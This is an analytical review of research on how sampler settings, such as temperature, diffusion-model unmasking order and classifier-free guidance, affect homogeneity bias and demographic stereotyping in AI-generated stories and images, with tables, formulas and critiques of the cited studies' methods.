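Average entropy contains information about variety, so Lee and Jeon's null result is evidence against very large differences between groups in how many ways a story might go. It is weaker evidence against small differences, because the entropy gaps in their study were at most about 5% of the average, while the comparison across tasks, prompts and models covers a far wider range.

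### One story for each prompt

The design of the revised study also makes entropy and similarity hard to compare. Lee and Jeon had each model write one story per prompt for each group, then compared the 200 stories about each group with one another, which gives 19,900 pairs per group and 79,600 in total. Every pair therefore came from two different prompts, such as one about a moral dilemma and another about learning an ancestral language. Entropy instead measures how many ways the model could have continued a story for the same prompt.

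A model that always wrote the same story for a given prompt would have zero entropy, but its 200 stories could still differ greatly if the prompts differed. A model could also spread its probability across many possible words at every step and still give all 200 stories the same theme, such as pride in one's heritage. Homogeneity bias in this study could therefore come from recurring themes without any difference in entropy.

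DeepSeek-V3's entropy for stories about White men was 0.20 bits, about a quarter of GPT-4o mini's 0.82, but its stories were only slightly more similar to one another (an average of 0.32 compared with 0.30). Phi-4 had the highest entropy, at 1.15 bits, and also the most similar stories, at 0.35. If a fourfold difference in entropy has so little effect on similarity, we shouldn't expect a difference of one or two percent between groups to explain homogeneity bias in this design. We also shouldn't expect the absence of such a difference to rule out concentrated probabilities.

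A closer test would have a model write many stories for each prompt and group, record the occupations, problems and endings in them, and calculate the entropy of these instead of tokens. Researchers could also stop a story just before a decisive word, for example after "He worked as a", and compare the probabilities of the possible next words. Lee and Lai's test of one-word answers, which showed no consistent racial gap, is close to this, but its prompts fixed the situation.

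### Changing the temperature

*Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4* (Lee, 2025) tested whether homogeneity bias in GPT-4o mini changes with temperature and top-p. The model wrote 50-word stories about 60 computer-generated faces from 15 male and 15 female sets. Each set included one face that people perceived as Black and one that they perceived as White. The faces in a set share the same features and expression, so the racial comparison is unusually well matched.

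Lee varied one setting at a time and left the other at its default of 1. At each value, the model wrote 50 stories about each face, or 3,000 in all. Lee compared the stories within each group and standardised the similarities separately for each value. The regression allowed for some pairs of faces producing more similar stories than others. The table gives differences in standard deviations, and a positive number means that stories about Black people or women were more alike.

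| Setting | Black compared with White | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Temperature 2 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Top-p 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Top-p 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Top-p 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Top-p 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Top-p 1 | 0.16 | 0.43 |

The bias was in the expected direction in 19 of the 20 results. The racial gap shrank as the temperature rose, as the occupation example predicts, but the gender gap grew until the temperature reached 1.5. Lee concludes that changing these settings may reduce some biases but is not a general solution.

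The direction of the bias is more reliable than its size. The study ran the same setting twice, once as a temperature of 1 and once as a top-p of 1, and the racial gap was 0.25 the first time and 0.16 the second. With the reported standard errors of 0.0018, that difference would be about 35 standard errors, so the reported values are far too small, probably because the pairs overlap, as in the ChatGPT study. The decline from 0.33 to 0.25 between temperatures of 0 and 1 could therefore be chance.

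A temperature of 0 and a top-p of 0.2 should produce almost the same stories. At a temperature of 0, the sampler always picks the most likely token. At a top-p of 0.2, it does the same whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.2, which is nearly always. Yet the racial gap was 0.33 at a temperature of 0 and 0.09 at a top-p of 0.2. With so little randomness, the 50 stories about each face are mostly repeats, so the comparison depends on roughly 30 distinct stories per racial group, and a few unusual ones could change the result a lot.

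Even so, a gap at a temperature of 0 is informative, because that setting removes nearly all randomness for every group. If stories about different Black faces are still more alike than stories about different White faces, the model's most likely words must vary less from one Black face to another. A model could have this bias while being equally certain of its next token for Black and White faces. Similarly, in Ziaei's survey experiment, the spread between simulated people came entirely from differences in their most likely answers.

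The results at the highest temperature are harder to interpret. Stories in all four groups became less alike as the temperature rose to 1.5, then more alike at 2. Lee suggests that more randomness may be counterproductive beyond some point. A simpler explanation is that the text broke down. At a temperature of 2, very unlikely tokens appear often enough to make sentences incoherent, and an encoder may represent garbled stories similarly because none of them has a clear subject. If so, the reversal of the racial gap at this temperature is weak evidence of how the model portrays the groups.

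The male and female faces came from different sets, so the gender gap may have arisen because the 15 women looked more alike than the 15 men. Adjusting for the resemblance of particular pairs doesn't remove such a difference between whole groups. A study with many more faces, or with written labels, could check this.

Lee and Jeon argue that their entropy results explain why raising the temperature doesn't remove the bias. If a model is equally uncertain about every group, a higher temperature should make stories about all of them more varied without closing the gap between them. This explanation is plausible for gender, but it doesn't fit the racial gap, which nearly disappeared at a temperature of 1.5. Raising the temperature also isn't enough to restore variety in general, since much of the uniformity in Liu's decoding test remained at 1.5.

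### Temperature and stereotyped content

Temperature can also affect how often a model produces stereotypes, whether or not its portrayals of a group are too alike. Pandey and Chhetri (2026) tested this with more than 2,400 pairs of English sentences about Nepali society, in which one sentence has a stereotype and the other contradicts it. One pair contrasts the claim that Tharu men are suited to farming rather than studying with a sentence about Tharu men who excel academically.

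The researchers measured bias in seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, in two ways. For agreement bias, the model rated its agreement with each sentence from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted how often the stereotyped sentence got the higher rating. For completion bias, the model continued the first six tokens of the stereotyped sentence, and the researchers checked whether the result was closer to that sentence or to its opposite. They tested different sampler settings on 405 of the sentence pairs.

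As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, agreement bias increased from 36% to 43%, but completion bias stayed between 74.0% and 75.5%. Pandey and Chhetri conclude that randomness amplifies explicit bias and that the bias in what models write is more deeply embedded. They describe the relationship between temperature and completion bias as U-shaped, although completion bias peaked at a temperature of 0.3 and varied by only 1.5 percentage points.

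The rise in agreement bias could come from random variation in the ratings rather than greater prejudice in the models. If a model rated sentences at random, the stereotyped one would get the higher rating about half the time, so adding noise should move a score of 36% towards 50%. Noise would also raise the score by breaking ties, which count as unbiased. The average difference in ratings among the biased pairs rose too, from 25 to 27 points, but noise would also increase that figure because it includes only pairs in which the stereotyped sentence got the higher rating.

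The completion measure has a more basic problem, which is that the reported 74–76% of stereotyped completions can't come from the stated rule. Under that rule, a completion counted as stereotyped if its similarity to the stereotyped sentence was more than 0.7. The average similarity was about 0.22, and since this kind of similarity can't be negative, at most 32% of completions could have exceeded 0.7. The researchers may have counted every completion that was closer to the stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. That would favour the stereotyped sentence, because its opening words were the prompt. The stability of this measure is therefore weak evidence that temperature leaves stereotypes unchanged.

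AI-written code can be biased when it uses someone's race or gender to make a decision. Studies of this bias also report that temperature has modest and inconsistent effects. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the bias rate of standard models from 0.51 to 0.43 but lowered their code quality from 0.71 to 0.65. A reasoning model's bias rate hardly changed. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found no single temperature that minimised bias in all four models it tested.

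We should expect a modest reduction, because temperature never changes which option is most likely. In the occupation example, raising the temperature moved probability from the main occupation to the other six, regardless of how many real people work in each. A higher temperature can therefore make a portrayal less stereotyped without making it more accurate.

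## Samplers that favour the majority in diffusion models

At a temperature of 1, an ordinary language model's sampler picks each word with exactly the probability the model assigns it. Diffusion models build a whole text or picture over many passes, and their samplers can produce a common option more often than the model's probabilities imply, at any temperature.

### Filling in the blanks

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps. At each step, it computes word probabilities for all the remaining blanks at once. The sampler then draws a tentative word for each blank and keeps only a few of them. *Who Gets Unmasked?* examined how the choice of which words to keep affects the gender of characters in stories by two open models, LLaDA (about eight billion parameters) and Dream (about seven billion).

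At each step, LLaDA's default sampler draws a word for every blank and keeps the words with the highest probabilities. Suppose the model gives "He" a probability of 0.6 and "She" 0.4 at some blank. If the sampler draws "She" rather than "He", it is more likely to discard the word and draw again at the next step, when "He" may come up. This has been called peeking, because whether the sampler fills a blank depends on which word it has drawn there.

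A sampler can keep the drawn word from affecting a blank's score by using the blank's highest probability, which is 0.6 here whichever word it draws. In one step of a story generated by LLaDA, a blank where the sampler had drawn "She" ranked 25th out of 28 under the default rule and 3rd under this alternative. Switching between the two rules takes one line of code.

The researchers derive how much peeking changes the odds. Let q(v) be the probability of drawing word v at a blank, aₜ(v) the probability that the sampler then keeps it at step t, and Sₜ the probability that the blank is still empty at that step. If nothing written elsewhere changes q or aₜ, then for any two words v and u,

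P(v) / P(u) = [q(v) / q(u)] × Γ, where Γ = Σₜ Sₜ aₜ(v) / Σₜ Sₜ aₜ(u)

Γ is 1 without peeking, and at least 1 with peeking if v is the more probable word. The researchers estimated Γ by comparing how often the samplers kept majority and minority pronouns. Their estimates were 2.3 for LLaDA and about 50 for Dream, although Dream's 95% interval runs from 21 to 185. With a Γ of 2.3, an option with a probability of 40% appears in the text only about 22% of the time (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2.3)).

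### Comparing the stories with the model's own probabilities

To measure what the sampler adds, the researchers estimated how often the model itself would make the main character a woman. They ran the model once on a completely blank story, found the early position where gendered pronouns had the highest total probability, and calculated the share of that probability that went to female pronouns. They call this share the model's "belief" about the character.

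The single-pass method was checked against a slow procedure that should reproduce the model's probabilities, generating one word per step at a temperature of 1 with no peeking. Across 60 occupations with 120 stories each, the expected share of female pronouns from the single pass correlated with the share in the stories at 0.97 for LLaDA and 0.95 for Dream. The average error was 4.9 percentage points, compared with about 3.2 from chance alone.

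The main experiment used more typical settings, with a temperature of 0.5 and two words per step. Each sampler wrote 20 stories for each of three prompts per occupation. For managers, LLaDA's belief was 66% female, but its default sampler wrote a female manager in only 21% of stories. To summarise all the occupations, the researchers fitted

log[s / (1 − s)] = α + β log[b / (1 − b)]

where b is the belief and s is the share of female characters in the stories. If the stories match the belief, β is 1 and α is 0. A β above 1 means that the stories exaggerate whichever majority the model already has, and a negative α means a general shift towards men.

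| Sampler | β, LLaDA | β, Dream |
|---|---|---|
| With peeking (LLaDA's default) | 1.80 | 2.97 |
| Without peeking | 1.53 | 2.33 |
| Blanks filled in random order | 1.49 | 2.16 |

Much of this exaggeration remains without peeking. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds of any single choice, which alone would give a β of 2. Removing peeking lowered β by only 0.28 in LLaDA (95% interval 0.08 to 0.51) and 0.64 in Dream (0.26 to 1.29). Without any general shift towards men, LLaDA's two values of β would turn a 40% belief into about 33% with peeking and 35% without it.

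This difference is far smaller than a Γ of 2.3 suggests, because the formula assumes that text elsewhere in the story has no effect. That text has usually settled the character's gender before the sampler writes the first pronoun. In 65% of LLaDA's stories, one gender already had more than 90% of the pronoun probability by then. If "He" has a probability of 95%, a Γ of 2.3 raises it only to 98%.

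### The effect of writing order

The more likely cause of the missing female managers is the order in which the sampler fills the blanks. Peeking can't explain them, because the model's initial majority was female and a Γ of 2.3 would have raised women's share from 66% to about 82%.

LLaDA's default sampler first fills in the words the model predicts with the most confidence. On prompts where the model assigned a 40 to 60% probability to a female character, this order produced a share of female characters about 14 percentage points below an even split, with or without peeking. Filling the blanks in random order produced no such shift.

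To find out where the shift arose, the researchers stopped LLaDA's stories just before the first gendered word and finished all of them in random order. Men made up 69% of the characters when the sampler had written the beginning in order of confidence, compared with 49% when it had written the beginning in random order. The earlier words must therefore have made a man more likely, even though none of them was gendered. Writing faster strengthened the effect, raising the share of men on these balanced prompts from 55% with one word per step to 80% with four under LLaDA's default sampler.

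It isn't clear which words are responsible. Leaving gendered pronouns, titles and nouns out of the confidence ranking made little difference in LLaDA. Writing order doesn't explain Dream's results either, because Dream shifted towards men even when it wrote in random order.

These experiments measure who appears in stories, not how varied the portrayals of each group are. A test on 250 survey questions comes closer to measuring variety. At a temperature of 1, LLaDA's answers with peeking had 42% of the entropy of the model's belief, compared with 78% without peeking. On 14% of the questions, at least 90% of the answers with peeking were the same, even though the model's belief gave no option more than 70%.

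The questions didn't mention any group, so this is sameness in general. But peeking could also cause homogeneity bias in the same way as a low temperature, by making one group's uneven splits more lopsided while leaving another group's even splits unchanged.

### Why a higher temperature doesn't help

Raising LLaDA's temperature to 1 hardly reduces the exaggeration that comes with peeking, as the table shows. The last column gives a language model's fluency ratings, from 1 to 5, for the stories without peeking.

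| Temperature | β with peeking | β without peeking | Fluency without peeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.00 | 1.81 | 3.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.44 | 3.16 |
| 0.7 | 1.78 | 1.16 | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.73 | 0.76 | 1.72 |
| 1.3 | 1.43 | 0.57 | 1.01 |

A higher temperature makes the sampler draw unlikely words more often, but a peeking sampler then discards most of them. Without peeking, β reaches 1 at a temperature between 0.7 and 1, but the writing is already poor by then. At a temperature of 1, 87% of these English stories contained Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters.

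### Choosing the pronoun first

The proposed remedy, Fork-First Sampling, chooses the character's gender before the sampler writes anything else. It runs the model once on the blank story, draws a gender at random, puts the matching pronoun where the story's subject is likely to be, and lets any ordinary sampler fill in the rest. The draw can use the model's own probabilities or a target such as equal numbers of men and women.

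When the draw followed the model's own probabilities, β was 1.04 for LLaDA and 1.05 for Dream. With the equal target, the share of women was within 1.4 percentage points of half in both models, and at least 98% of the characters kept their assigned gender. Fluency also improved, by 0.42 points for LLaDA and 0.28 for Dream.

Stating the gender in the prompt also produced equal numbers, but it changed the stories. Fluency fell by 0.55 points in LLaDA, and the share of stories that treated the character's gender as unusual rose from 0.3% to 3.4%. When the prompt asked for a story about a woman mechanic, LLaDA repeated the sentence "She was a woman mechanic". When the sampler placed only the word "she", the story was about a mechanic named Sarah who finds a hidden compartment in an engine. This is good evidence that naming a marked identity in the prompt can change what a story is about, because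 a female character did not have that effect when the prompt didn't mention her gender.

Fork-First Sampling controls only one choice, which must fit in a single token, such as a pronoun or an answer letter. It can't yet choose among names, which often take several tokens. Because it follows the model's belief, it also preserves the model's stereotypes. LLaDA's beliefs correlated at 0.80 with the real share of women in each occupation, and for characters who use the pronoun "xe", both the model's belief and its stories had the wrong pronoun about 95% of the time. Equal numbers of men and women don't make the portrayals of either more varied. With Fork-First Sampling, stories from the same prompt became slightly more alike by one measure of repeated phrases.

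### How image generators follow a prompt

Most image generators have a different setting that can favour a majority. At each step of turning noise into a picture, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty one. Classifier-free guidance then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

guided prediction = empty-prompt prediction + w × (prompt prediction − empty-prompt prediction)

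The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 1, the guided prediction is the same as the prediction with the prompt. Higher values make pictures follow the prompt more closely but reduce their variety. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the default scales of three popular open generators as 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2.

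In an idealised form, which Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, state for each step, guidance makes the probability of an image proportional to

p(image) × p(prompt | image)^w

The first factor is how likely the image is without a prompt, and the second is how well the prompt fits it. Suppose that, without a prompt, half of a model's pictures of people show women, and that an occupation's name fits pictures of women 1.5 times as well as pictures of men. At w = 1, women's share is 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%. At w = 7.5, the ratio of women to men becomes 1.5^7.5, or about 21 to 1, and women's share is about 95%.

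Guidance strengthens whatever sets the prompt apart from the model's unprompted pictures, which is not always the majority trait. Suppose women appear in 62% of the unprompted pictures and in 55% of the pictures for some occupation at w = 1. Women are still the majority for that occupation, but men are more common than in the unprompted pictures, so guidance favours men. By the formula, the share of women falls to 34% at w = 4.

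Bayes' rule shows what this does to a prompt that names a group. Up to a constant, the formula is the same as

p(image | prompt) × [p(image | prompt) / p(image)]^(w − 1)

The ratio in square brackets measures how much more common an image is with the prompt than without it. The formula is nearly the same as the rule Bordalo and colleagues proposed for human stereotypes, in which people multiply a trait's true share by a power of its representativeness. The only difference is that guidance compares the group with all pictures rather than with another group. If 10% of a model's pictures of Irish people and 2% of all its pictures of people show red hair, the formula raises the Irish share to 77% at w = 3. A sampler could therefore stereotype a group, and make it look more uniform, even if the training pictures had accurate proportions.

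### Why real generators depart from the formula

The sampler applies guidance to noisy pictures at every step, so the finished pictures may not follow the distribution that the formula gives for clean ones. Kim and colleagues therefore distinguish the distribution that guidance is meant to produce from the one it actually produces. The network's predictions are also approximate.

The example with women and men also simplifies by assuming that the prompt fits all pictures of women equally well. Suppose instead that every picture of a man has a fit score of 1, half the pictures of women have a score of 0.5, and the other half have a score of 1.5. The averages are equal, so women's share is 50% at w = 1. At w = 7.5, it is 91%, and almost all of these women come from the half that fits the prompt better. Differences in fit within a group can therefore both change how often the group appears and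 reduce its variety.

### What guidance does to the people in pictures

*How I Met Your Bias* (2025) points out that earlier research on bias mostly treated the network and its sampler as a single system. Kim and colleagues separated the two by keeping the network fixed and changing the guidance scale.

They began with handwritten digits in two colours, where they knew the correct proportions. Each digit stood for an occupation and its colour for gender, and between 20 and 80% of the examples of each digit were red. At a guidance scale of w = 1, the generated shares were about two percentage points from those in the training data. The gap grew as the scale increased, and about two thirds of the change came between the two lowest scales. They also tried an older form of guidance that uses a separate classifier. When they trained that classifier on data with the colours reversed, the same image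 model shifted in the opposite direction. Guidance can therefore exaggerate an imbalance that the model would otherwise reproduce almost exactly.

The effect on pictures of people was smaller than the idealised example suggests. The researchers generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance scales and calculated the difference between the highest and lowest share of women for each occupation. This difference averaged 15.9 percentage points on FLUX.2 and 9.9 on Stable Diffusion 3. On Stable Diffusion 3, the share of women averaged 38.8 points from half across the scales, so most of the imbalance must already have been present at the lowest scale.

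The results for 25 occupations with known workforce figures show why the majority doesn't always gain. The experiment compared the lowest guidance scale with the highest, using four prompt wordings for each occupation.

| | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male jobs: prompts where men's share grew | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Average growth in those prompts | 8.4 points | 18.2 points |
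| Mostly female jobs: prompts where women's share grew | 70.8% | 39.6% |
| Average growth in those prompts | 5.2 points | 13.1 points |

Kim and colleagues trace this asymmetry to the empty prompt. When women's share started below about 61% on Stable Diffusion 3 or 63% on FLUX.2, guidance tended to reduce it, which suggests that the unprompted pictures lean towards women. When the researchers adjusted the empty prompt towards men, these thresholds fell to 52% and 50%, and the asymmetry shrank. This experiment is stronger evidence than the thresholds alone because it changed the suspected cause directly. The researchers suggest that developers may have added more women to the training data, which would have inadvertently made guidance favour men. They could not check this because neither model's training data is public.

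Increasing guidance on Stable Diffusion 3 had no consistent effect on racial balance. The largest racial group's share rose in images of authors but fell in images of singers and scientists.

Rahman and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 also suggest that the model matters more than the scale. Across the range of scales, lawyers looked mostly male and librarians mostly female, while scientists stayed close to an even split. But the tests measure the average probability that a classifier assigns to a masculine appearance, and the scientists wore goggles, so a score near one half could mean that the classifier was often unsure.

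### Prompts that differ from captions

A generator can also appear to exaggerate its training data when researchers compare its output with the wrong part of that data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is now several generations old but whose training images and captions were public.

They generated pictures for 62 occupations from prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with training pictures whose captions mentioned the occupation. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures, their measure of amplification is

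A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

The prompts never mentioned gender, so it is fairer to compare the generated pictures with training pictures whose captions don't mention it either. Compared with all the training pictures, the model seemed to amplify imbalances by 12.57 percentage points on average. But leaving out pictures with gendered captions can change the balance of the training data. Among the training pictures of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had a caption that mentioned gender, compared with 30% of those showing men. For engineers, 25% of all the training pictures showed women, but only 10% of those without a gendered caption did, the same share as in the generated pictures.

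| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

Choosing comparable captions removed about 65% of the apparent amplification, and using the captions as prompts removed about 95%. This is a selection effect, as with text that names a group, because the pictures whose captions don't mention gender are more stereotyped than the training set as a whole.

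The last row doesn't rule out an effect of guidance. A detailed caption often settles the person's gender, leaving guidance little to exaggerate. If 40% of captions clearly describe women and 60% clearly describe men, sharpening the result for each caption still gives about 40% women overall. With a vague prompt that produces women 40% of the time, guidance could change that share much more. In the test with captions as prompts, amplification was higher for captions without gender words, but still small, at 2.05 points.

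Some of the 4.35 points of amplification that remained with ordinary prompts could come from guidance, and some from differences between prompts and captions that the researchers had not removed. The remaining amplification depended heavily on the prompt's wording. It was 1.11 points for prompts beginning "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for those beginning "A portrait photo of".

### The default person in current generators

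Audits of commercial generators can't separate the model from the sampler in this way, because users can't see how the systems work, but they do show how narrow the final output can be. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) collected 1,600 pictures each from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in January 2026, using four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Face-analysis software classified 96% of the people as White, and it classified 94% of Gemini's people as women and 71% of GPT's as men.

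The two systems thus had nearly the same racial default but opposite gender defaults. GPT's gender default also changed with the wording, from 99% men for "a human being" to 73% women for "someone". A default that varies this much is hard to attribute simply to how often men and women appear in the training pictures.

The racial categories do not capture all the variation in skin tone. The software classified none of the people in Gemini's images as Black, but their skin tones were darker and more varied than those of the people in GPT's images. Balestrio notes that make-up and lighting may explain part of this difference.

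Human judges in *EquiSteer* (2026) also found a White majority in images from open models. They classified 66–68% of the people generated by SDXL and SANA-1.5 as White, at most 8% as Black and at most 8% as Indian. Each figure comes from only 50 pictures, so the exact shares are uncertain, but Black and Indian people were clearly rare.

### Faces and objects within one group

A generator can show some groups too rarely but still portray each group with plenty of variety, or the reverse. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* found such a mismatch when it compared three generators on 150 prompts that gave a person's occupation, home or surname, with 100 pictures per prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo differed most from American census figures but had the widest range of skin tones. Imagen 4 Fast, a Google model, showed White people more often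 than the other two did, with lighter and more uniform skin tones. All the prompts asked for a plain ID photo, which makes skin tones easier to compare but removes differences in clothing and setting.

The same paper cites an earlier finding by Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan that, among prompts naming a stigmatised identity, those naming an ethnicity produced the least varied skin tones. The guidance formula would predict this if the model relies on skin tone to identify the group, but a lack of variety in the training pictures could also explain it.

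*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) provides indirect evidence about gender. Its classifier identified gender correctly in 94% of photographs of real people, and in all of the 10,000 pictures of men and 10,000 pictures of women that SDXL generated. SDXL seems to produce almost none of the ambiguous faces that occur among real people. This could mean that the generated men and women differ too much from each other, that each group varies too little, or both. Part of the improvement may also come from clearer pictures, since real photographs vary more in lighting, angle and age.

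Naming a group in the prompt can make pictures uniform even when they show no people. Choi, Lee and colleagues (*When Cars Have Stereotypes*, 2025) asked five generators for eight kinds of object, either with no group or for one of nine groups, as in "car for women". They made 20 pictures for each combination and used a vision model to record features such as colour and shape. Cars for men were mostly sedans, while cars for women were compact cars or hatchbacks. In 26.6% of the combinations of generator, object and group, all 20 pictures shared at least one feature, such as a rose gold colour for women's laptops.

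That percentage alone doesn't show that naming the group caused the sameness, because some features might be just as constant without it. The researchers also measured how far each group's objects differed from those generated when the prompt named no group, which is more informative about stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was smallest for middle-aged people (0.222) and White people (0.234), and largest for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295). Small samples inflate all these figures. For example, with five equally common colours, two sets of 20 pictures from the same source would differ by about 0.07. But this inflation should be similar for most groups, so the ranking still suggests that middle-aged and White people are closest to the generators' default.

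Preference training may also make generated images more alike. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that image models trained to score highly with a reward model produced similar faces, styles and layouts even when the prompts varied.

Instructions to avoid bias can worsen homogeneity within groups. When Choi and colleagues added such instructions to their prompts, the objects generated for different groups became more alike, as intended, but so did the objects within each group. The generators had replaced several stereotyped designs with a single safe design used for every group.
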